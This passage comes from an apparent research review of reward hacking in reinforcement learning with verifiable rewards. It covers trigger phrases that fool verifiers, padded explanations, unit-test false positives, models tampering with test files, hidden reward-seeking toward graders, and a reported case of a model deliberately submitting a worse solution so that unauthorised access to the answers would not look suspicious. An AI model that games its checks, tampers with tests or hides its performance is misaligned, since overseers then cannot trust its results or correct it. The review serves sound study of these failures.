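Here S_t is the set of sampled answers that contain the trigger, and A*(y) is the advantage of answer y under the true verifier's rewards. In the divisor example, correct answers have an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. If "Certainly" appeared in one correct and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage would be (1.73 − 0.58)/2, or about +0.58. If "Certainly" appeared only in wrong answers, its conditional advantage would be −0.58. A positive value means answers with the trigger tend to be better than the policy's other answers to the same problem.

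To see how this affects training, the researchers trained OLMo3-7B about 60 more times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
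| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage caused plateaus, because the policy could use them while still doing the arithmetic. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse. For example, when the phrase was "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage did no harm because they died out.

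Egashira and colleagues say that these rarer phrases disappeared because true correctness did not reinforce them. That can't be the whole explanation, since the flawed verifier accepted every answer that contained them. When a verifier accepts two kinds of answer, the more common kind tends to increase its lead, and this may also have contributed. OLMo3-7B was right about 16% of the time at the start, so correct answers were almost three times as common as "let me verify" but only slightly more common than "reason step by".

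In another experiment, the researchers halved the range of errors accepted by the verifier that allowed near misses, so that it accepted them only above the right value, or only below it. The verifier now accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, yet final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo3-7B. Aiming for the exact value is still a good strategy when near misses pass on both sides, but when they pass on only one side, the policy gets more reward by aiming towards that side.

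Occasional use of the true verifier helped some runs much more than others. Using it instead of the flawed verifier at one step in ten turned most of the plateaus into delays. The "python" run still collapsed, only slightly more slowly, and preventing the collapse took the true verifier at every second step. Using it that often would save little money if it is too expensive to use throughout. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The flawed verifier then accepted every response, so its groups gave no learning signal, and nearly all further learning came from the steps with the true verifier.

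These experiments cover one narrow task with verifier errors that the researchers wrote by hand. A real verifier may have several weaknesses at once, and they may depend on the problem as well as the answer.

### Four outcomes under an exact reward

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses a test bed in which explanations can be scored exactly. A list of access rules allows or blocks a software agent's action based on ten features of the situation, and the model must explain the decision by naming the features that matter. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so the researchers could calculate every minimal set of features that settles a decision. The true reward combines precision (the share of named features that matter) with recall (the share of needed features that the model named).

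They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against several degraded versions of this reward, and also scored every rollout with the exact reward. The model started with a true reward of 0.731. Two runs trained on the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905. The runs with flawed verifiers fell into four groups.

| Outcome | What the verifier did | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Checked that the named features were enough to settle the decision, and ignored superfluous ones | 0.667 and 0.639 |
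| Starvation | Checked only the decision | 0.714 |
| Dilution | Misread, at random, whether the model had named each feature (15% or 30% of the time) | 0.678 and 0.648 at 15%, 0.641 at 30% |
| Little or no harm | Used an outdated set of rules, confused similar features, or relied on a language model to read the explanations | 0.806 to 0.875 |

In the first padding run, the verifier's score on held-out cases reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The policy had learned to name more features than it needed. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three determined the decision. A verifier that measured only recall had the same weakness, and the true reward with that verifier ended at 0.692.

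In the run where the verifier checked only decisions, the model nearly always gave the right one, so all eight rollouts in a group usually passed. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports that 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. The true reward hardly changed in that run. But when the researchers repeated the experiments with different software, one run with little learning signal ended with a true reward 0.094 below its control's, even though its pass rate stayed close to 100% throughout. Padding lowered the true reward by about as much under the same conditions.

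Three of the four noisy runs ended below their starting point, so "dilution" understates the effect. With ten features, misreading 15% of them affects about 80% of explanations. At 5%, the true reward still reached 0.821.

### Unit tests with natural errors

The verifier errors in these two studies were artificial. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) instead used errors that already existed in MBPP, a popular collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. MBPP+ later added roughly 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of the problems, using the original tests as the reward in one set of runs and only the added tests in the other. Each set had five runs of 400 steps, and only the reward tests differed between sets. Zhang preregistered the comparison, fixing the main measure and the largest acceptable loss before the main runs began.

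During training, the original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the extra tests. On 292 held-out problems scored with the extra tests, policies trained on the extra tests did only 0.20 points better than those trained on the original tests (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). This met the preregistered standard of ruling out a loss of 1.5 points or more.

False positives did not become more common either. Among the programs that the original tests accepted, the share that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang then did 12 new runs of 800 steps with two other small models, and none showed a reliable increase in the share of groups where every accepted program was a false positive. The statistical test was sensitive enough to make this convincing for deepseek-coder-1.3b, but for Llama-3.2-1B it would have missed a rise of about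 four percentage points 63% of the time.

The standard of 1.5 points was generous, because training added only about two points to held-out accuracy. The interval is still consistent with the original tests having reduced that gain by roughly a third. Effects on particular problems may also have been larger. On held-out problems whose original tests were weak, the policies trained on the original tests did 1.60 points worse for Qwen but 1.39 points better for deepseek-coder. Zhang treats both figures as exploratory.

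Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives from the main Qwen runs and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong programs. Many of the others had failed the extra tests because of faults in those tests, invalid test inputs or time limits. Some of the 8.37 points therefore came from correct programs that the extra tests rejected, rather than from weak original tests.

### Auditing a verifier before training

Zhang could predict before training where false positives would occur. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhang calculated what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training, and the correlations for the two other models were 0.81 and 0.70. On the problems that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared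 with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the tests for just 18 problems would have removed about half of all false positives.

The audit works less well on hard problems. If only one of the 16 programs passes the original tests, and it also passes the extra tests, the problem looks clean based on a single program. Zhang later found 74 problems that had passed the audit but whose tests accepted incorrect programs during training.

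*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* includes an audit that doesn't need a model. The researchers wrote explanations of known quality, compared them in pairs, and measured how often each verifier preferred the worse one, counting ties as half. This rate, which they call the selection error, was at chance for the verifier that checked only decisions, 0.208 for the one that ignored superfluous features, 0.132 for the one that measured only recall, and 0.030 for one that confused similar features. The researchers also recorded whether each verifier scored explanations too high on average ("optimistic") or too low ("pessimistic").

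Together with the share of steps that gave any learning signal, the audit explained most of the differences in damage across their first set of runs:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Here damage is the true reward lost compared with training on the exact reward, s is the selection error, and u is the share of steps with a signal. The fitted β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. Measuring u takes a short pilot run, so predicting damage requires a model, although computing s does not.

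The researchers fitted the formula after these runs had finished, so its close fit is not a successful forecast. Their replication was a fairer test. The verifier that rewarded padding lowered the true reward in all ten new runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the drops were between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiments, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The audit therefore seems useful for predicting the kind of failure but not its size.

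The larger β for optimistic verifiers can also mislead, because it need not mean a larger total loss of true reward. The recall-only verifier was optimistic, and the one that misread 15% of features was pessimistic. They had similar selection errors and lowered true reward by about the same amount, roughly 0.18 and 0.19 in runs with the same seed. The optimistic one has a larger β because half of its steps gave no signal, so the loss happened over fewer updates.

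### Shortcuts that take over

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a shortcut that works on a whole class of problems. Each puzzle describes trains heading east or west and asks for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The usual verifier checks whether the rule gives the right direction for the trains in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing which trains go east, without finding any rule.

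To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. A real rule still works because it refers to properties like colour, while a list of names fails. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the usual verifier and one with the renaming check as its reward. With the usual verifier, the training reward and the reward under renaming rose together until about step 250. The training reward then kept climbing while the reward under renaming levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the copy trained with the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

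This is good evidence that the verifier caused the shortcut, although there was only one run of each kind. True performance stalled but did not fall, so the run doesn't meet this report's definition of reward hacking. A developer would still have wasted half of the run on progress that was not real.

Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 of these puzzles to finished models. GPT-5-nano used the shortcut on 368 and GPT-5 on only four. GPT-5-mini used it on none at low reasoning effort and on more than 80 at high effort. None of the models trained without RLVR used it. But OpenAI has not published how it trained its models, so the researchers had to presume which ones were trained with RLVR. The open Olmo models make a clearer comparison. Olmo-3-32B never used the shortcut, while Olmo-3.1-32B, which had a longer RLVR run, used it 13 times.

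A policy can also learn a shortcut from training examples it sees before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an arithmetic game in which the model must reach a target number using a given set of numbers. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. The training reward depended on the returned test, and the researchers separately checked each solution against the original puzzle.

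Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to tamper. The researchers then gave the other six about 15,600 worked examples written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only examples that passed the test, as developers commonly do, but o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of these. All six models still had tampering rates near zero when reinforcement learning began. Tampering rates for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then peaked at 80% to 90% during training, and the two models' true performance fell. Llama-3.1-8B, another of the six, hardly tampered.

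Removing the cheating examples beforehand kept tampering near zero in Qwen2.5-7B and gave the best true performance of any version tested, about 78%. A separate test with three smaller models fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that cheated. Tampering started later when the share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%.

The setting made cheating unusually easy. The model was prompted to return edited versions of both files and told that it would earn a reward only if the test passed. Many training systems don't let the model edit the tests. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how a habit of cheating spreads than about how often it would arise in practice.

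When the verifier is a language model, the shortcut can be even simpler. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which 94.26% of a policy's outputs turned into a stock phrase for introducing a chain of reasoning, with no reasoning after it. In another experiment, by Li, Wu and Liu, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned within about 170 steps to give empty answers that the judge accepted. Training the judge further on inputs known to fool it prevented these collapses, but a new search still found inputs that fooled it between 8.75% and 31% of the time. By contrast, the judge in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* ranked explanations almost as the exact reward did, and the policy trained on its scores did about as well as the controls.

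### Does training select errors or amplify them?

Zhang argues that training selects errors the model already makes and does not teach it to exploit the tests. GRPO can only reinforce answers the model has sampled, so the model must make an error before training can reward it. Egashira and colleagues, for example, trained an instruction-tuned Qwen model with the verifier that accepted any answer containing "python". The model never wrote the word, and it learned as well as it would have with a perfect verifier.

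Zhang found that false positives were as common in the first few steps as they were later. Zhang also looked for 11 persistent errors in the untrained models. Among untrained programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, nine of the 11 errors were at least as common as they were after training. On the problem behind the largest of these errors, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different, so the policy had not settled on one trick. Training still rewarded errors. In 11.9% to 13.9% of the groups with at least one pass, every accepted program was a false positive, so only false positives received positive advantages.

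The best evidence for amplification comes from Khalifa and colleagues, whose two most affected models went from almost no tampering to tampering most of the time. Cheating also spread beyond the training task. The researchers measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, did so by cheating. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after learning from the worked examples and 17% after reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 3% in the original model and 38% at the end of training. On these problems, the models cheated by writing the expected outputs into their solutions instead of altering the tests. A language model judged which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial. These increases suggest that training did more than change which answers the models gave to their training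 problems.

Helff and colleagues directly compared two copies of one model trained on the same puzzles, and the use of lists grew only when the verifier accepted them.

These results are easier to reconcile if "selection" means pure filtering, which leaves the hacked share on each problem unchanged. Zhang's steady share of false positives is consistent with filtering. But in the "python" run, Qwen3-1.7B's true accuracy fell from about 21% to 0.6% while its pass rate rose. Filtering could not have caused that, so training clearly can amplify errors.

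There is much less evidence that training can teach a model an error it never made before. In the HumanEval comparison, the original models already cheated in a few per cent of their passing solutions. In the Countdown experiments, a tampering rate near zero could still include rare cases for training to find and reinforce. Training therefore seems to select errors that models already make, but this doesn't tell us how common those errors will become.

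One possible reason Zhang's false positives did not grow is that the wrong programs had little in common. A trigger word, a padded explanation or an altered test works on nearly every problem, so each success reinforces the same behavior, whereas a mistake in one particular function earns no reward on the next problem. This explanation would fit the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, where wrong answers spread more when the same one was accepted for many problems. But Zhang's training changed the models so little that any growth in errors might not have had time to appear. An experiment with larger models and natural errors that many problems share could distinguish between these explanations.

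### Does reach matter more than rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm from a verifier error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. In their account, random errors mostly slow learning because the policy can't learn to trigger them. False positives that it can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Other systematic errors gradually reduce accuracy or do limited damage.

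Several of the arithmetic experiments support this. The "python" error severely harmed two models that wrote the word but had no effect on one that never did. Egashira and colleagues also tried a verifier that accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range. Most policies had difficulty producing answers in that range, and the error only delayed their learning. It did the most harm when the range was around 300 tokens, close to the length answers reach in normal training.

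Zhang's results fit less well. Gupta and Joshi list them under errors that the policy cannot exploit, but the untrained models were already making these errors and earning rewards for them, and the errors still did not spread. Being within the policy's reach therefore seems necessary for a false positive to take over, but not sufficient. Similarly, "Certainly" and "python" were both within reach, but only one caused collapse.

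The rate at which the verifier accepts the trigger also matters. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept wrong answers containing "python" 80% of the time instead of always, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. One run began to collapse and then recovered after about step 100. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the error, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier. This makes sense if correct answers compete with the trigger for reward. A policy that is right 85% of the time earns more reward from answering correctly than from using a trigger that works half the time, but less than from using one that always works.

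Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the 50% result to the trigger's conditional advantage being too low. But conditional advantage depends only on the true verifier, so it doesn't change with how often the flawed verifier accepts the trigger. They also say that the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name these two factors but do not propose multiplying them, and their four example phrases don't fit the rule. In order from the lowest product to the highest, the final accuracies are 2%, 89%, 72% and 68%.

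The survey's conclusion is therefore most useful as a warning against relying on an average error rate. It is harder to use for forecasting, because a developer would need to know in advance which errors the model can find. Sampling the untrained model revealed them in Zhang's case, where false positives were common from the start. It would probably have missed the tampering in Countdown-Code, where the two worst-affected models had tampering rates near zero at the start of reinforcement learning and rose above 80% during training.

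## What changes in longer runs and with stronger models

A verifier's error rates depend on the answers it receives, and training changes those answers. An audit before training can find errors in the starting model's answers, but not in answers that only a later policy would write. Some verifiers become much less accurate as a run continues or as the model producing the answers gets stronger. Long training may also teach a policy to aim for whatever its grader rewards.

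### Why error rates change when the verifier does not

Suppose a verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers that don't hedge and 60% of wrong answers that do. If 5% of the starting model's wrong answers hedge, the overall false-positive rate is 4.9%. If half of the wrong answers hedge later in the run, the rate rises to 31%, even though the verifier has not changed.

Training can raise the false-positive rate even when it only filters. In the earlier filtering example, the verifier accepted about 6% of the starting model's wrong answers. At the optimum with β = 0.3, it accepts about 65% of the policy's wrong answers, because training has removed most of the ones it rejects. The hacked share is still 20%. A rising false-positive rate on the policy's own answers is therefore a normal by-product of training, and the hacked share better indicates whether accepted errors are increasing relative to correct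 answers.

False negatives can become rarer as a policy learns the format the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to put their final answers in a LaTeX box to satisfy a popular mathematics checker.

The largest measured change in their survey comes from outside reinforcement learning, in a verifier that judges solutions without a reference answer. As the model generating the solutions got stronger, the share of wrong answers the verifier accepted (its false-positive rate) rose from 32% to 83%. No policy was training against this verifier, so reward did not select these errors. More likely, stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Even if the verifier accepted every correct answer, J would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.17.

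The same verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. The survey doesn't specify whether both results describe the same set of answers. If a verifier accepted 83% of wrong answers and rejected 49% of correct ones, J would be −0.32, and training would make correct answers rarer. Errors on hard problems also matter more late in a run, when the model has little left to learn from easy ones.

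Evidence from reinforcement learning itself is less direct. Gupta and Joshi report that a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, lost accuracy during training when nobody updated it. In another run, the reward from a fine-tuned language-model judge diverged from the true reward near step 450. They call declining accuracy a hypothesis for verifiers that compare answers with a trusted reference. That caution seems right, because an answer key doesn't get easier to exploit as the policy improves, although a loose rule for extracting the answer might.

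A longer run also gives the policy more time to find errors that were there from the start. In one experiment from the survey, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies never exploited two of them and began to exploit the other six after 68 to 478 steps, so a 60-step pilot run would have missed all six. In another experiment, the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it. It failed at first and mostly stopped trying, so a check at that point would have been falsely reassuring. It later succeeded, and one small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating on 99.9% of its attempts.

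### Majority votes as answer keys

Drift is clearest when the reference answers come from the policy itself. In majority-vote training, the most common answer in each group becomes the reference, and every rollout that matches it earns a reward. This lets developers train on problems without known solutions.

Rewarding rollouts that match the majority answer works better at first than one might expect. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the right answer is 24, two of eight rollouts answer 20, and the other six give six different wrong answers. The majority answer is 20, which is wrong, but six of the eight rewards are still right because the other six rollouts are correctly marked wrong.

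The advantage disappears as the policy becomes more consistent. Let c be the share of problems on which the majority is right. On the remaining problems, let m be the share of rollouts that give the majority answer and a the share that give the correct one. The verdicts on those two kinds of rollout are wrong and all the others are right, so the accuracy of the rewards is

c + (1 − c)(1 − m − a)

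With c at 37% and reward accuracy at 92%, m and a must add up to only about 13%. But training rewards agreement, which raises m. If every group became unanimous and no group's majority answer changed, reward accuracy would fall from 92% to 37% while the pass rate rose to 100%. In the divisor example, once seven of the eight rollouts answer 20, the pass rate has risen from 25% to 88% and only one of the eight verdicts is still right.

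Real runs show the same pattern. In one, about 80% of the rewards were correct at first but only 48% were some 260 steps later, even though the policy was earning more reward. In another, rollout accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the training reward rose. Growing agreement on each problem can hardly explain a fall that large, since it would preserve majority answers that were already correct. The policy must have lost those too, perhaps by learning a response it could repeat across many problems so that its rollouts always agreed.

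Differences in run length and training set size seem to explain why results for majority-vote training conflict. On a small set of problems, the method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. On large training sets, one study found that every reward derived from the model's own outputs eventually led to collapse. Even the most stable settings collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps, so a researcher who stopped early could reasonably have concluded that the method worked.

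### Weak and strong rubric judges

When training a policy to give medical advice or scientific explanations, developers often have a language model judge each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and reward the policy for each criterion the judge marks as met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared the judge used in training with a panel of three frontier models from different families. With weak judges, the training reward rose a great deal, but the gains did not carry over to the panel's scores. The weak judges gave credit for partly met criteria, points that an answer only implied, and material on roughly the right topic.

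Gupta and Joshi found that under a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrongly credited grew from 39% to 65% during training. Under a strong judge, the share showed no such trend.

The strong judge solved only part of the problem. When other judges compared whole answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The judge was applying the rubric mostly correctly, so its error rate could stay low even while the reward trained the policy to give worse answers.

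### Measuring whether a policy aims at its grader

A padded explanation exploits a particular weakness in a verifier. A capable policy could learn a more general strategy, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls reward-seeking. The paper defines this as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking policy behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' intentions, so neither the pass rate nor the training update can distinguish the two.

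The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as memos and news articles. Some described a grader that preferred one style of Python code, and others described users who preferred the opposite style. One copy of the model trained on these documents, and a second copy trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. The measure is

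Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂

where R₁ is the share of solutions in a given style when the grader wants it and the users don't, R₂ is the share when the preferences are swapped, and logit R is log(R/(1 − R)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

They used documents because a model might disbelieve a strange preference stated in the prompt, or recognise it as a test. They also had to give the grader and another party opposing preferences. In preliminary tests, the documents described only one party's preference, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that EU law supposedly required, reasoning that the leadership must endorse EU law.

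To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it was right for the grader and leadership versions, but it showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible, since the original model already favoured the grader. This still leaves a gap in the validation, because the comparison between users and grader is one of the most important.

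The researchers then tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the opposing party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gap changed little in comparisons without the grader, such as users against leadership, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general. The increase was clear on the short Python tasks and on one set of tasks that involved a promise, but results were mixed on two other sets that the researchers examined closely.

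A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular file-editing tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and leaders who demanded honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewards completion | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Δ |
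|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents, so the belief that the grader wanted completion didn't make it dishonest. Only the belief that the grader wanted honesty changed its behaviour. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after training on either set of documents, perhaps because both sets discussed honesty at length. The checkpoints differed in the same way in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

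Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with RLVR on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the unit tests. On the short Python tasks, the shift towards the grader's preferred style averaged 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the version that cheated. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models had probably learned something more general than how to edit tests.

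The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from one run of one model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Either Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking or the method failed to detect it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model may only reflect a poor setup.

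### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

To track how unrewarded traits spread alongside rewarded ones, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, let s(y) measure how strongly answer y shows a trait, and let w(y) be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait then changes by

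Cov(w, s)

which is the covariance of w and s under the old policy. If half of all answers show a trait, and an update makes those answers 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely, the covariance is 0.05 and the trait's share rises from 50% to 55%. The equation doesn't indicate why those answers did better. In the paper's small GRPO simulation, it followed the spread of traits very closely.

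Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about this have mostly been qualitative. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring and comparing these pressures, and tests it on several training pipelines. It predicts that, with computing power held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

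Varied training can favor reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader rewards, over tricks that work on only one kind of task. If all 1,000 updates in a run come from one kind of task, a trick specific to that task can benefit from all of them. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each such trick can benefit from only ten, while reward-seeking can still benefit from every update. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can win out even if it is very rare at the start, provided that training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs, and plotting the variety needed against the initial rarity on logarithmic scales gives nearly a straight line.

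This complicates the usual remedy for a shortcut, which is to add problems on which it fails. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, a wrong answer did not spread easily when it earned no reward on many of the problems. But added problems don't penalise a policy that correctly anticipates its grader, because the policy earns reward on them too. Still, the prediction is about relative advantage and does not imply that every long run ends in reward-seeking. A model with enough straightforward ways to solve its training tasks may gain nothing from thinking about the grader.

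### What laboratories found in their own training runs

Several disclosures from 2026 describe models reasoning about their graders during training. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic reported that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their output accordingly. The company also monitored the model's internal activity and, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, found signs that the model was aware of a grader but had not said so.

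Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represented easily exploited environments differently from those that were hard to exploit. This distinction grew over training, as did the model's unspoken reasoning about graders. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The model seems to have earned some of its reward by using that representation, although interfering with a network's activity can also lower its performance for other reasons.

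The o3 checkpoints showed reward-seeking more openly. On tests designed to reveal it, two of them reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and chose a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. The tests invited this behaviour, so these rates don't indicate how often it happens in normal training.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos describes a case where the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Monitoring for implausibly high scores would not have caught this.

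It is unclear how far such habits spread beyond graded tasks. Højmark and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that models rewarded for overt cheating also behaved worse on unrelated prompts. A later Anthropic experiment by Qi and colleagues, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, found a more limited effect. The researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. It cheated readily on graded tasks, but did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to cheating, grading or benchmarks, refusing, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers said they would grade the task and made a grader visible, the model would do things it had otherwise refused to do. That result fits reward-seeking better than a general change of character.

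Released models may be cheating less. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, measured how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Models from several other companies had rates above 10%. These figures describe finished models after safety training, so they don't show how cheating changes during reinforcement learning.

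A low cheating rate can also mean that cheating has become harder to detect. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Højmark and colleagues saw models side with the user over the grader because they recognised the conflict as a test. Both points make a good score on a cheating benchmark weaker evidence that a model doesn't cheat, though neither shows that the new models are hiding anything.

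### Can a fixed reward survive a more capable policy?

A pessimistic reading of this evidence is that any fixed reward eventually fails as models become more capable. Every practical reward is a simplified stand-in for what its designer wants, and a stronger policy can find more of the answers on which the two differ. Gupta and Joshi describe an account of this kind by Wang and colleagues, who attribute reward hacking under human feedback, AI feedback and verifiable rewards to what they call proxy compression. They trace the weakness of RLVR to rewarding answers without checking the reasoning behind them.

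Some direct evidence supports this view. Policies too weak to produce a trigger can't exploit it, so greater capability can turn a harmless error into a harmful one. In another experiment from the survey, policies learned to fool judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, whatever the judges' size. Judges that did reason seemed harder to fool, but the policies trained against them learned to write outputs that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used as their standard. Checking against a stronger judge can therefore miss a growing error rate.

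But errors don't always grow. The false positives in Zhang's unit tests stayed about as common over 800 steps, and the strong rubric judge showed no upward trend. In Helff and colleagues' train puzzles, the gap between the reward and its stricter version widened with one fixed verifier but stayed near zero with another. These examples count against the claim that a reward must fail because it is fixed. A program that checks sums exactly will still judge them correctly when the policy is far more capable.

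Letting the reward change with the policy is not a reliable remedy either, because an update helps only if it brings in information that the policy did not supply. The majority-vote reward changes at every step, and it drifted faster than most fixed verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe a reward based on how certain a model is of its own answers. When researchers froze the model that scored certainty, the policy was exploiting it by about step 100. Training remained stable for all 150 steps when the scorer changed along with the policy, but longer runs in other studies collapsed.

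The pessimistic view is therefore too strong for exact checkers and more plausible for judges and incomplete tests. The runs in which errors did not grow are also weak evidence about highly capable policies, because Zhang used small models on short programs, and the survey notes that policies in the studies it covers rarely exceed 32 billion parameters. The survey also found no study that trained agents on long tasks and examined how errors in checking their work affected the agents.

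## Passing more often without solving more problems

Pass rate can mislead even when the verifier makes no errors for the policy to exploit. It rises when the policy learns to solve new problems, but also when the policy becomes more consistent on problems it could already solve. That gain in consistency can make the policy less likely to solve problems it used to solve only occasionally.

Suppose that before training, a policy solves one problem 90% of the time and a second problem 10% of the time. After training, it always solves the first but solves the second only 2% of the time. The average pass rate has risen from 50% to 51%, which looks like slight progress. If the policy instead gets 16 attempts at each problem and needs only one success, then before training it would almost certainly solve the first and would have an 81% chance of solving the second (1 − 0.9^16), for an average of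 91%. After training, its chance on the second is 28% (1 − 0.98^16), and the average falls to 64%.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes, so the ordinary pass rate is pass@1. On a problem with pass rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. At large k, this average approximates the policy's coverage, which is the share of problems it can solve at all.

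Drawing k answers once and checking whether any passes would give a noisy estimate. The standard method samples n answers, where n is at least k, counts the c answers that pass, and calculates

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no passing answer. In the divisor example, two of eight rollouts passed. Of the 70 possible sets of four rollouts, 15 contain no pass, so the estimate of pass@4 is 79%. Putting the observed pass rate of 25% into 1 − (1 − p)^4 would give 68%, and that shortcut is too low on average. When k equals n, a problem simply counts as solved or unsolved, and one passing answer out of 256 can decide which.

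### How a policy loses rare solutions

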